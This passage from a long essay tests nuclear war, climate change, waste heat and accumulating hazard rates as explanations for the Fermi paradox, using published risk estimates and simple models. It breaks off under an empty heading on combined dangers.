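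Damage to crops would be far more dangerous, but Xu and colleagues say the effects of the extra ultraviolet light on animals and farm plants have yet to be quantified. Most studies of refuges concentrate on the cold and dark, which peak in the first few years. A refuge that survived those years on its own harvests could still lose crops to ultraviolet light in the seventh. Survival is therefore not certain, but this risk doesn't make extinction likely, since survivors could grow crops under shade or choose hardier ones, and the ozone layer would eventually recover.

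### Estimates of extinction

Luke Oman, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the 2007 simulation, estimated in a 2012 interview for the blog Overcoming Bias that a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. He compared the war with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which humans survived with only stone tools.

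In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave his own rough odds that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and artificial intelligence that humans fail to control at 1 in 10. According to Slate Star Codex's review of the book, Ord expected a nuclear winter to be worst in temperate, inland regions, while tropical islands, Australia and New Zealand would have a good chance of keeping enough people alive to repopulate the Earth.

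The third set of figures comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 and described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events over a few months or years, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. They explained their forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave it 6%. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

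The three sources measure different things:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Conditions and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Everyone dies | If a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, including collapse without recovery | Within a century, whether or not a war occurs | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of nuclear war | By 2100, whether or not a war occurs | 0.074%, or about 1 in 1,350 |
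| Tournament's nuclear experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of nuclear war | By 2100, whether or not a war occurs | 0.55%, or about 1 in 180 |

Oman's figure is even further below Ord's than it looks, because Oman assumed that the war happens, while Ord's figure includes the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of an all-out war this century were 10%, Ord's estimate would imply a 1% chance that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe, which is 100 times the top of Oman's range. Part of the difference comes from Ord's broader definition.

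The tournament also asked about nuclear wars that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of such a war before 2100, and experts gave 8%. Dividing their extinction estimates by these figures suggests that about one such war in 50 would lead to extinction according to the superforecasters, and about one in 15 according to the experts. The calculation is crude because it divides one median by another.

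Nobody can check these estimates, and the people who made them relied on much the same evidence. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to help explain the Fermi paradox. If a billion civilizations each fought the war Oman considered, and the risk of extinction were one in ten, a thousand times his highest estimate, 900 million would survive.

### Would nearly every civilization fight one?

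Hanson pointed out that a devastating war would probably have to happen before a civilization spread across its solar system, unless its weapons could destroy its sun, because a war on one planet would leave survivors on others. Nuclear war could therefore end a civilization only between the invention of the bomb and the first settlement that could survive without supplies from the home planet.

This period would end more gradually than Hanson's remark suggests. A small base on another planet would soon fail without spare parts, and a few missiles could destroy it. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) notes that a spacefaring civilization could also redirect asteroids as weapons, which would do far more damage than nuclear bombs. But even if the danger continues for centuries after the first settlements, this explanation still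 requires nearly every civilization to succumb before some group gets out of reach.

Human history gives little reason to expect this. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, when only one country had the bomb. This long peace is real, if limited, evidence that having the bomb doesn't quickly lead to using it. It would be weaker evidence if nuclear wars usually killed everyone, because nobody would be left after one to count the peaceful years, but most of the estimates above imply that nearly all nuclear wars would leave survivors. Countries have also cut their stocks from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 13,000, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

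Other civilizations might differ from ours in their politics. Humans built most of their nuclear weapons while two hostile alliances faced each other. Another species might unite under one government before it discovers fission, which would make nuclear war less likely, though it could still have a civil war. A third might have a hundred rival states and no stable deterrence, which would make nuclear war more likely. An explanation based on nuclear war has to cover both cases.

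Survival also depends on geography. Most likely targets on Earth are in the Northern Hemisphere, so the Southern Hemisphere would suffer less. A planet with thousands of scattered islands might have many such refuges, while one with a single crowded continent might have none. Biology could make an even greater difference. A species that hibernates, or that lives in the sea and feeds around hot vents on the ocean floor, could survive several years of darkness.

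How easily a species could build a nuclear bomb depends partly on the age of its planet's uranium. Uranium may exist on every rocky planet, but the simplest bombs need uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium on Earth today. Because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, the common form, its share falls over time. It was about 3.7% two billion years ago and will be about 0.14% two billion years from now. A species that evolved on Earth that late would find a first bomb much harder to build, since it would need to process far more uranium, and reactors that run on natural uranium would no longer work. Such a species might well reach space before it built a bomb.

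Astronomers could in principle look for planets where a nuclear war has taken place. Stevens and colleagues calculated what such a planet would look like from afar. We could not detect the flash from outside the solar system unless the war released at least a billion times as much energy. Fallout is more promising, as it could make the planet's upper atmosphere glow green for several years. Smoke and dust might darken the atmosphere for a decade or more.

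So far there is no sign of such a planet, but that tells us almost nothing. Suppose a billion civilizations had destroyed themselves in this way at random times over the past ten billion years, and each war left traces for ten years. The average number visible at any moment would be

1 billion × 10 years / 10 billion years = 1

There would be one such planet in the whole galaxy, and a telescope would have to be looking at it during the right decade.

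### Larger arsenals

All of these estimates concern wars that humans could fight with roughly the weapons they have now. When Bostrom listed nuclear war as an existential risk, he specified stockpiles "much greater than those that exist today", perhaps after a future arms race. The possibility of such stockpiles is the best case for nuclear war as a late filter, since another species might keep building weapons for a thousand years. Treaties, budgets and luck have shaped humanity's current arsenals, which are growing again, according to CISAC's announcement of Toon's lecture.

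Larger arsenals would kill more people directly, but their effect on the climate would probably grow much more slowly. The amount of soot depends on how much there is to burn, and a planet with ten times as many warheads doesn't have ten times as many cities. Once the major cities have burned, further bombs would fall on rubble, farmland and forest. The National Academies add that the loss of sunlight may level off when the smoke is thick enough. If the soot already blocks 99% of the light, doubling it can block at most the remaining 1%.

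More soot would also make the darkness last longer. Suppose that half of the remaining soot falls out every h years, and that crops can grow again once the amount drops below some level. If a war produces k times as much soot, the darkness lasts longer by

h × log₂(k) years

If h is three years, which is close to what some models find, doubling the soot adds three years of darkness. Ten times as much soot adds ten years, and a thousand times as much adds thirty. The actual increase may be smaller, because particles in thick smoke stick together and fall faster.

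Ten more years of darkness could still decide whether humans survive. Xia and colleagues' billion survivors depend on reduced harvests in places such as Australia. A much thicker cloud might end those harvests too, and few communities could store enough food for a decade. Toon compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which was physically similar but more extreme and killed about 75% of known species. Humans are large animals that need a lot of food, so extinction would be a serious possibility in a war on that scale. But unlike the dinosaurs, they can plan ahead, fish, and grow food under artificial light, and a civilization rich enough to build such an arsenal could probably also afford good shelters.

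Killing everyone directly would take far more bombs than exist. To estimate fallout, Stevens and colleagues imagined a 25-kiloton explosion on every square kilometre of land, and wrote that existing weapons would be enough. Their own figures don't support this. They put the world's arsenals at six million kilotons and the land area at 150 million square kilometres, which comes to 0.04 kilotons per square kilometre. The war they describe would need about 600 times as much explosive power.

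A civilization could also design weapons specifically to kill survivors. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned on American radio that hydrogen bombs could be built to spread enough long-lasting radioactivity to kill everyone on Earth. No country is known to have built such a weapon, which would kill its owners too, but a government might build one as the ultimate deterrent, hoping it would never go off. Such weapons are probably the most plausible way for a nuclear war to cause extinction, but they could explain the Fermi paradox only if nearly every civilization built them.

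A nuclear war would therefore have to be very different from the wars in the models to serve as a late filter. It would have to kill people in neutral countries, on remote islands and in prepared shelters, or leave them permanently unable to rebuild. It would also have to happen before any settlement in space could support itself, and on almost every planet, including those with a single government, few weapons or widely scattered land.

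Only some feature of the weapons themselves could plausibly make so many different civilizations fail. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a world with different physics, where anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Few civilizations might last long in such a world. But a real bomb needs rare material and a large industrial effort, so only a handful of governments have built one. The same physics applies around every star, so other civilizations should find the bomb about as hard to make as we did, at least until better technology makes it easier.

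## Climate change tested as an explanation

It is easier to imagine every civilization facing climate change than every civilization fighting a nuclear war, because climate change doesn't require enemies or a decision to attack. Any industrial civilization uses a great deal of energy, and the by-products warm its planet. The palaeontologist Peter Ward, who studies mass extinctions, thinks the outcome is usually fatal. According to the World Economic Forum's *There's a compelling reason scientists think we've never found aliens*, he told *New York* magazine that an "environmental filter" makes civilizations die off fairly quickly, and he compared it to past mass extinctions on Earth.

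Like nuclear war, warming can explain the silence only if its effects are permanent and nearly universal.

### Could burning fuel boil the oceans?

The worst possibility is a runaway greenhouse, in which a planet absorbs heat faster than it can shed it and its oceans boil away. The climate scientist James Hansen warned in 2009 that burning all the world's oil, gas and coal would bring a substantial chance of starting one. He thought that burning the tar sands and tar shale too would make it "a dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson reviewed the physics in *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) and concluded that adding carbon dioxide to the air is unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse, even in principle.

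A planet cools by radiating heat to space. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and its temperature is steady when it radiates the same amount. If it absorbs more than it radiates, the surface warms, and a warmer surface normally radiates more until the two amounts are equal again.

Water vapour limits this process. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and eventually there is so much vapour that heat from the ground can't escape directly to space. Only the upper part of the atmosphere still radiates to space, and its temperature no longer depends on the ground's. From then on the planet can emit only about 300 watts per square metre, even as the ground gets hotter. If it absorbs more than that, the oceans evaporate entirely and the surface keeps heating until it reaches about 1,100 °C and glows at wavelengths that water vapour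 lets through.

Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but it doesn't increase the sunlight that reaches the planet, so the Earth would still have to radiate only about 240 watts per square metre. That is well below the limit beyond which a runaway greenhouse begins. Venus, which receives nearly twice as much sunlight as the Earth, probably exceeded that limit. Goldblatt and Watson expect the Earth to exceed it in around two billion years, as the Sun brightens.

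A warmer Earth might reflect less sunlight, however, and therefore absorb more. It now reflects about 30%. To reach even a low estimate of the runaway greenhouse limit, 285 watts per square metre, it would have to reflect only 16% and absorb an extra 45 watts. Removing all low cloud would add about 25 watts and turning all land into dark ocean would add five, which together would not be enough. But Goldblatt and Watson stress that scientists poorly understand clouds and humidity in very hot atmospheres, so they don't completely rule out a runaway greenhouse.

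A moist greenhouse is easier to reach. In this state the oceans remain, but the average surface temperature is around 57 °C, which would be deadly within a lifetime. Water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere, and much more of it gets into the stratosphere, where it could destroy the ozone layer. Sunlight also splits some of the water and the hydrogen escapes to space, so the planet dries out, though far too slowly to matter to a civilization.

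Goldblatt and Watson cite a calculation that a moist greenhouse would need more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with about 430 today. They think this is probably more than we could produce by burning all conventional fossil fuels. But nobody knows exactly how much fuel there is, and other greenhouse gases or changes in cloud cover could add to the warming, so they conclude that the threat of a moist greenhouse can't yet be ruled out.

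### The limits of human heat tolerance

Heat could make much of the Earth uninhabitable long before a moist greenhouse began. People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air and can no longer carry away the body's heat once the wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in a wet cloth) passes about 35 °C. Several hours above that temperature are likely to kill even a healthy person resting in the shade.

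In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber used this limit to work out how much warming people could stand. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports Sherwood and Huber's conclusion that warming of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. It also cites simulations in which a rapid rise of only about 6 °C causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, because species that could stand the heat lose others they depend on.

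A rough calculation shows how much carbon dioxide it would take to cause 12 °C of warming. If each doubling warms the Earth by about 3 °C, a common central estimate, it would take four doublings from the level before industry:

280 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4,480 parts per million

If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 4.5 °C of warming, about 1,800 parts per million would be enough to cause 12 °C. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives a best estimate of 4.4 °C of warming by the end of this century in its highest-emission scenario. Reaching 12 °C would probably take another century or more of heavy emissions.

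Even if large parts of the Earth became too hot to live in, some people could move towards the poles or into the mountains, and others could spend the hottest days in cooled buildings or underground. Billions might die from heat, hunger and the conflicts that follow mass migration. But to cause extinction, the warming would also have to kill the people in the coolest places, where some land now too cold for crops would become farmland.

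A very hot Earth can support large animals, at least in some regions. In the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the Earth was at least 10 °C warmer than before the Industrial Revolution, yet early primates and many other mammals flourished, and relatives of today's alligators lived in the Arctic.

But the speed of warming matters as well as the final temperature. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) says that we are releasing carbon faster than at any other time in the geological record, and that by 2100 we may pass thresholds that triggered earlier mass extinctions. In the IPCC's worst cases, temperatures would return to Early Eocene levels by the 22nd century. Forests and the animals in them may not be able to move or evolve quickly enough. Humans can move crops and build shelters much faster than a forest can spread, but they depend on insects, soils and fisheries that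 might not recover for a very long time.

Ward's comparison with mass extinctions has a similar weakness. Climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions, according to *Climate Endgame*, and some of them involved temperature changes of around 10 °C, but complex life survived them all. These extinctions show that rapid warming can wipe out most species, but humans are unlikely to be among the first to die out, because they live on every continent, eat many kinds of food and can make their own shelter.

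### Underexplored or unlikely?

Kemp and colleagues call the possibility that climate change could lead to worldwide social collapse or human extinction "dangerously underexplored". One of their reasons is that forecasts of warming have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely, but more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Damage may also grow faster than temperature, which would make the tail of possible damage even fatter. They add that climate change has contributed to the collapse or transformation of many past societies.

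Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 sounds far less alarming, but it is compatible with *Climate Endgame*, which argues for more research. A danger can be both improbable and neglected, so that argument would hold even if Ord's estimate were right. But if Kemp and colleagues are right that few people have studied the extremes, Ord's estimate is based on little evidence and could be much too low.

In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. The new estimate makes a very strong response somewhat less likely, but it is little help in judging how societies would cope with 5 or 6 °C of warming.

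The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for the Fermi paradox. Even if every civilization faced 500 times the risk Ord estimates, half of them would still get through the century.

### Would every civilization warm its planet?

The case that climate change is universal among civilizations is much stronger than the case that it is fatal to them. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) argues that the laws of thermodynamics hold on all planets, so other civilizations that used a lot of energy must have changed their planets too. The argument assumes that such civilizations arise on more than about one in 10^22 habitable planets. At that rate, ours is likely not the first in the universe, but it could still be the only one in our galaxy.

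The astrophysicist Adam Frank and his colleagues have tried to work out what usually happens next. Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018), in *The Anthropocene Generalized*, wrote simple equations for a population and its planet. The population uses resources to run its technology, which lets it grow faster. This use also pushes the planet away from the conditions in which the civilization arose, and as conditions get worse, more people die. The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes:

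- **Die-off:** the population rises quickly, falls sharply and then settles at a fraction of its peak.
- **Sustainability:** the civilization switches to cleaner resources early enough, and both the population and the planet settle at steady levels.
- **Collapse without a switch:** the civilization keeps using the same resources and its population plunges.
- **Collapse despite a switch:** the civilization changes to cleaner resources too late, and after a period of apparent stability its population plunges anyway.

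The first outcome, the die-off, leaves survivors, and in the second, growth ends. It isn't clear whether the species dies out in the two collapses. Frank illustrated the die-off by asking people to imagine losing seven out of ten people they know, and he doubted that a complex technological civilization could survive it. But on a planet of ten billion, three billion would remain, which is more than the Earth's population in 1950.

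The researchers based the model partly on Easter Island. They estimated that its population fell from a peak of 10,000 to about 2,000 by the 18th century. Some archaeologists and geneticists now doubt that the population crashed before Europeans arrived. Even if it did, the islanders did not die out.

The same group made the model more realistic in a later paper. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, assumed that civilizations get their energy by burning fuel. Carbon dioxide builds up in proportion to the population, and a climate model converts it into warming. More carbon dioxide also stands for better technology, so it raises the birth rate. Warming raises the death rate as follows:

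extra death rate = R₀ × (warming / tolerance)²

R₀ is the population's growth rate before industry, and the tolerance is the amount of warming at which the extra deaths cancel that growth. Savitch and colleagues set the tolerance at 5 °C for humans. Warming of 10 °C would then cause four times as many extra deaths as 5 °C. With suitable settings, the model closely matches the rise in Earth's population and temperature since 1820.

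They then simulated the Earth in different orbits and with different starting amounts of carbon dioxide. On most of the planets they considered suitable for complex life, warming stopped the population from growing well before it reached the planet's limit of 20 billion people. In one run, the population peaked at 10.5 billion and halved over the next two centuries.

Some planets were much safer than others. A planet farther from its star needs more carbon dioxide to stay warm, and further emissions warm it less because warming depends on the proportional increase in carbon dioxide. An extra 280 parts per million doubles Earth's pre-industrial level, but adds only about 5% on a planet that starts with 5,500. The population reached 89% of its limit on such a planet, but peaked at around 20 million people on one that started with only about nine parts per million.

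Savitch and colleagues found that climate crises are probably common, but their results don't show that the crises are fatal. They define a crisis as climate change cutting population growth short. In their equations, carbon dioxide never leaves the air and the civilization never changes its behaviour, so conditions keep getting worse until the population dies out. They chose this simplification because they wanted to know how easily a civilization triggers a crisis, and they left its response for later work.

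### Similar planets, different politics

The best-known objection to climate change as the filter concerns that response. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, an existential risk researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, told Howell in 2014 that it would seem extraordinary for all civilizations "to encounter such similar political failures". Civilizations could differ in when they notice the problem, how well they cooperate and how much they value the future. A species whose members lived for a thousand years might be more careful with its climate, because those who burned the fuel would still be alive to suffer the consequences.

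Their planets would differ too. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that a species on a highly volcanic planet might power its industry with geothermal heat. Another planet might have very little coal, which would slow industry but also limit warming. Others would be more vulnerable than Earth. A planet slightly closer to its star might already absorb nearly 300 watts per square metre, so that a small loss of cloud would set off a runaway greenhouse. A small planet would also need to absorb less starlight than a large one to reach a runaway greenhouse, because weaker gravity changes the level from which its atmosphere radiates. Climate change might well sterilize some of these planets, but the same differences would protect others.

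The political failure is arguably not a coincidence, because whoever burns fuel gets the whole benefit, while the harm is spread over the planet and much of it falls on later generations. If Hoyle was right that competition produces intelligence, most intelligent species may find it hard to limit their fuel use. This is a good reason to expect many civilizations to act too late. But it doesn't explain why they would all die, because a collapse removes most of the industry that causes the warming. Carbon dioxide already in the air would continue to do harm for thousands of years, but the survivors would add little to it.

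Frank has considered the possibility that no civilization gets through its sustainability crisis. He said the challenge might be like "threading a needle or crossing a wide valley", and argued that we need to know much more about how planets respond before we can tell which is right.

### Waste heat

A civilization that gave up fossil fuels would still warm its planet, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. Human energy use now releases only about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the extra greenhouse gases trap about 2.7. But the heat grows with energy use, and even clean nuclear power produces it. In 1975, von Hoerner, who had proposed the four endings for civilizations in 1961, was among the first to consider this heat as a limit on them.

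Balbi and Lingam calculated how long this growth could continue. They found that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earthlike planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. In their basic model, the warming from waste heat is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 240)^(1/4) − 1]

where 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre and 240 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

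Waste heat is also more dangerous than carbon dioxide in one respect. It is an additional source of energy, so the planet has to radiate more to get rid of it. About 60 watts per square metre of waste heat, on top of 240 from the Sun, would bring the Earth to the 300-watt limit and could start the runaway greenhouse that carbon dioxide probably can't. Starting from today's 0.04 watts, growth would lead to these results:

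| Effect on the Earth | Waste heat in watts per square metre | Years from now at 1% growth | Years from now at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 6 °C | 21 | 630 | 315 |
| Warming of 12 °C | 43 | 700 | 350 |
| Runaway greenhouse limit | 60 | 735 | 370 |

More efficient machines would delay this only briefly. Balbi and Lingam note that solar panels on the ground add less heat, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the planet anyway. Ideal panels would add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear plant supplying the same power. But at 1% annual growth, energy use more than triples in about 120 years, which would cancel the benefit.

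Waste heat is the best physical argument for an environmental filter, because it applies to any planet and almost any source of energy. However, it leads to extinction only if energy use keeps growing while the planet becomes unbearable. At 1% growth a year, a civilization would take about a century to go from 6 °C of warming to the runaway limit, and would have to almost triple its energy use in that time. If it collapsed, its waste heat would fall at once, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air.

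Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a civilization. In the first, it goes extinct. In the second, it stops growing or shrinks, and may then last for a very long time. In the third, it moves its power stations and heavy industry into space, where they can shed heat without warming the planet. It might also cool the planet by shading it from its star.

The third path leads towards the expansion that a late filter is supposed to prevent, and a civilization near the limit would have plenty of energy for it. Sixty watts per square metre across the Earth's surface is about 1,500 times as much power as humanity uses today. Over about four hours, it adds up to the kinetic energy of a 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light.

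It is less certain that civilizations would have enough time. Balbi and Lingam note that chemical rockets would take around 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars, and that making another planet habitable might take as long. A growing civilization would have only a thousand years. But it doesn't need another habitable planet to move its industry into orbit, and the deadline no longer applies once it has done so.

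### Running out of trees

In *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, Bologna and Aquino (2020) reach a bleaker conclusion from a model of people and forests. In the model, the number of people the Earth can support is proportional to the area of forest, and people destroy the forest at a rate proportional to their numbers. The population rises to a peak, which they call the "no-return point", and then crashes, either to a low steady level or to extinction.

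They model technology, measured by energy use, as growing in random bursts. Humanity succeeds in the model if it learns to capture the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10^26 watts, before its population peaks. Even assuming that technology doubles every two years during periods of growth, they put the chance of success below 10%. They suggest that the same is true of other civilizations, and that the answer to Fermi's question could be that "(almost) everyone is dead".

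The model is a poor guide even to the Earth. The version they consider more realistic allows about 170 people for each square kilometre of forest. With about 40 million square kilometres left, the largest population the Earth could support would be

170 × 40 million = 6.8 billion people

But the world population was already 7.5 billion at the time of writing, according to the paper, and is now more than eight billion. In a more generous version, with 700 people per square kilometre, the peak comes around 2130. Both versions assume that people never slow deforestation.

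Their standard of success is also very high, because a civilization must capture all of the Sun's power, about 40 trillion times what they estimate humanity uses now. It could send ships to other stars with a tiny fraction of that power, and it could avoid the crash by protecting its forests.

If Bologna and Aquino's model were right, it would make the paradox harder to explain. Its successful civilizations surround their stars with solar collectors, which are among the easiest alien structures to detect. If only one civilization in a thousand succeeded, a galaxy that had produced a billion civilizations would have produced a million that could build these collectors. Bologna and Aquino acknowledge that we know nothing about alien ecosystems and that other planets may not depend on anything like trees, but they argue that any intelligent species would exploit whatever resources it had.

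### Survivors who grow slowly

Limits on growth could also explain the silence without civilizations dying out. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that Hart expected aliens to spread through the galaxy as humans have spread over the Earth, with each settlement founding more settlements. They doubt that any civilization can keep up such rapid growth. Those that try may collapse, while others may grow slowly or stop growing and last for a very long time. They give the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as a human example of slow growth.

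Under the sustainability solution, many civilizations could still be alive, with advanced technology and perhaps a few colonies, whereas self-destruction explains the galaxy's silence by their disappearance. Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude from the silence only that there are no rapidly expanding civilizations. Their solution overlaps with Ward's filter because it also allows for civilizations that grew too fast, collapsed and left survivors, but it doesn't require any civilization to die out.

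*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* similarly proposes that a civilization whose growth drives it towards burnout either collapses or recognizes the danger and chooses stability over growth. Either outcome would fit the absence of civilizations that use the energy of whole galaxies. The paper acknowledges that no evidence yet supports the idea.

Slow growth has to be extremely slow to explain the absence of settlers. The galaxy's 100 billion stars represent about 37 doublings from a single star. A civilization with the average head start of 1.9 billion years could therefore have filled the galaxy by now if it had doubled its number of settled stars once every

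1.9 billion years / 37 ≈ 50 million years

A shortage of resources on the home planet, however severe, would not rule out such slow growth. The ships could also be slow. To cross 100,000 light years in 1.9 billion years, the frontier would have to advance at about 16 kilometres per second, slightly slower than Voyager 1 is now leaving the solar system.

Nearly all sustainable civilizations would therefore have to stop spreading almost completely for hundreds of millions of years. Environmental limits give them a reason to stop growing on one planet, but not a reason never to settle another, and Haqq-Misra and Baum say that a slowly growing humanity could still colonize space. The solution works better for civilizations that send out only a few small probes. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that a probe between one and ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt undetected, and they recommend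 searching the solar system for one.

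## Whether repeated or combined dangers could do better

The tests so far have mostly treated each danger as a one-time event. But a civilization that keeps its weapons and industry runs the same risks every year, and a small yearly risk becomes a near-certainty if it continues for long enough. This is the strongest defence of self-destruction as an explanation for the silence, because civilizations would only have to remain exposed for a few thousand years, without being unusually warlike or foolish.

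The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a given kind of disaster occurs. If it stays constant, the chance of surviving for T years is

e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, 37% of civilizations survive for a century. About one in 22,000 survives for 1,000 years, and only two in a billion survive for 2,000. In a galaxy with a billion civilizations, the pass rate can't be much above three in a billion, so a 1% risk could explain the silence if every civilization needed 2,000 years to begin expanding.

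Smaller risks take longer to have the same effect. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 per century, is about 0.001% a year. At that rate, it would take nearly two million years to reduce the surviving civilizations to three in a billion, which is long enough for Bostrom's probes to settle the whole galaxy.

### A model with many possible attackers

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this reasoning into a model of how long civilizations last. He was worried about technologies that could give thousands or millions of people the destructive power that only a few leaders have today. His model has two quantities: E, the number of people or groups able to end the civilization, and P, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The hazard rate is roughly E × P, and half of all civilizations are gone after about

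0.7 / (E × P) years

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects advances in biotechnology to raise E enormously. If a civilization has a million possible attackers, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying it, half of all civilizations end within about 700 years, and half of the rest end in each 700 years after that. After 56,000 years, only one in 10^24 remains, which is enough to account for the whole Great Filter. If the number of attackers grows by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

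The model assumes that the first attack always ends the civilization, that near misses have no effect, and that every civilization has the same E and P. It also counts a civilization as ended when it can no longer communicate across space, even if people survive.

Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which attacks are less deadly. Each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of launching an attack that kills about half the population. That means about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet the average civilization lasts 8,000 years before extinction, presumably because attacks become rarer as the number of possible attackers falls.

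### Near misses and careful civilizations

Whether nuclear war can explain the silence depends on how often it ends civilizations permanently, which may be far less often than wars occur. If a civilization has a 1% chance of nuclear war each year but only one war in 100 ends it permanently, its annual risk of permanent failure is 0.01%, and it has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The superforecasters' estimates imply that about one very deadly nuclear war in 50 would cause extinction. With that figure and the same annual chance of war, 82% of civilizations would last 1,000 years.

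Differences between civilizations matter even more. Suppose that the average hazard rate is 1%, but that rates vary according to an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and very high ones are rare. The share that survives for T years is then

1 / (1 + average rate × T)

After 1,000 years, the share of civilizations still alive is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, compared with one in 22,000 if every civilization faces a hazard rate of exactly 1% a year. The civilizations at highest risk die early, so the average hazard rate among the survivors falls to about 0.09% a year. After a million years, one in 10,000 is still alive, or 100,000 out of a billion. Reducing the share to three in a billion would take about 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

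Sotos reaches the opposite conclusion about variation because he considers the attackers within a single civilization. For a given average probability of attacking, a civilization is in more danger if some people are much likelier to attack than others, since one person who is certain to attack is enough to end it. But variation between civilizations helps some of them survive, and a few survivors are enough for there to be signals to detect.

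The exponential distribution is only a guess, and it favors survival because it lets some civilizations get very close to zero risk. If no civilization could reduce its hazard rate below 0.1% a year, at most about two in a billion would survive 20,000 years. Explaining the Fermi paradox by self-destruction therefore requires a minimum risk that no civilization can escape, not just a high average risk.

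Sotos gives some reasons why the risk of self-destruction might not fall over time. New methods of attack may keep replacing old ones, and a defence is useless unless people can deploy it in time. For some attacks, a defence may be impossible in principle. But if civilizations learn to reduce their risk, many could last indefinitely. If the risk starts at 1% a year and steadily declines, halving every century, 24% of civilizations would never destroy themselves.

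### The time needed to leave

A civilization has to survive on its home planet only until it expands. Bostrom thought that humans might build self-copying probes in "decades, centuries, or millennia", and this range makes an enormous difference:

| Years before expansion | Survivors if all have a 1% hazard rate | Survivors if all have a 0.01% hazard rate | Survivors if rates vary around an average of 1% |
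|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 82% | 5% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 37% | 1% |

Only the figures in the second column come close to explaining an empty galaxy with a billion civilizations, and only if every civilization needs about 2,000 years or more before it expands. If the time before expansion also varies, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 years, 9% of civilizations survive long enough to expand even when all of them face a 1% annual risk.

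Settlers on other planets can destroy themselves too, but Sotos recommends modelling each planet separately. If ten independent settlements each had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of all ten failing in the same century would be about 1%, compared with 63% for a single planet. The survivors could also resettle the places that failed. Sotos adds that civilizations would last longest where interstellar settlement is easiest, such as where habitable planets are close together, so even under his own model there is reason to expect lifetimes to vary across the galaxy.

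Much lower hazard rates could explain why we have had no contact with other civilizations. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that lifetimes between about 5,000 and 100,000 years fit the lack of contact, because civilizations could exist at the same time and still miss each other. However, an average lifetime of 5,000 years means a hazard rate of only 0.02% a year, and 82% of such civilizations would have at least 1,000 years to start expanding.

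Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets that can move forward and backward between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age". They find that even if habitable planets are common, the median chance that we would have received a signal by now is below 42%. It falls below 6% if life typically takes as long to reach the Space Age as it did on Earth. But they count only signals from within a limited distance, over the roughly 65 years we have been able to listen. The model doesn't include settlers, who could have arrived at any time in Earth's history.

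### Several dangers at once

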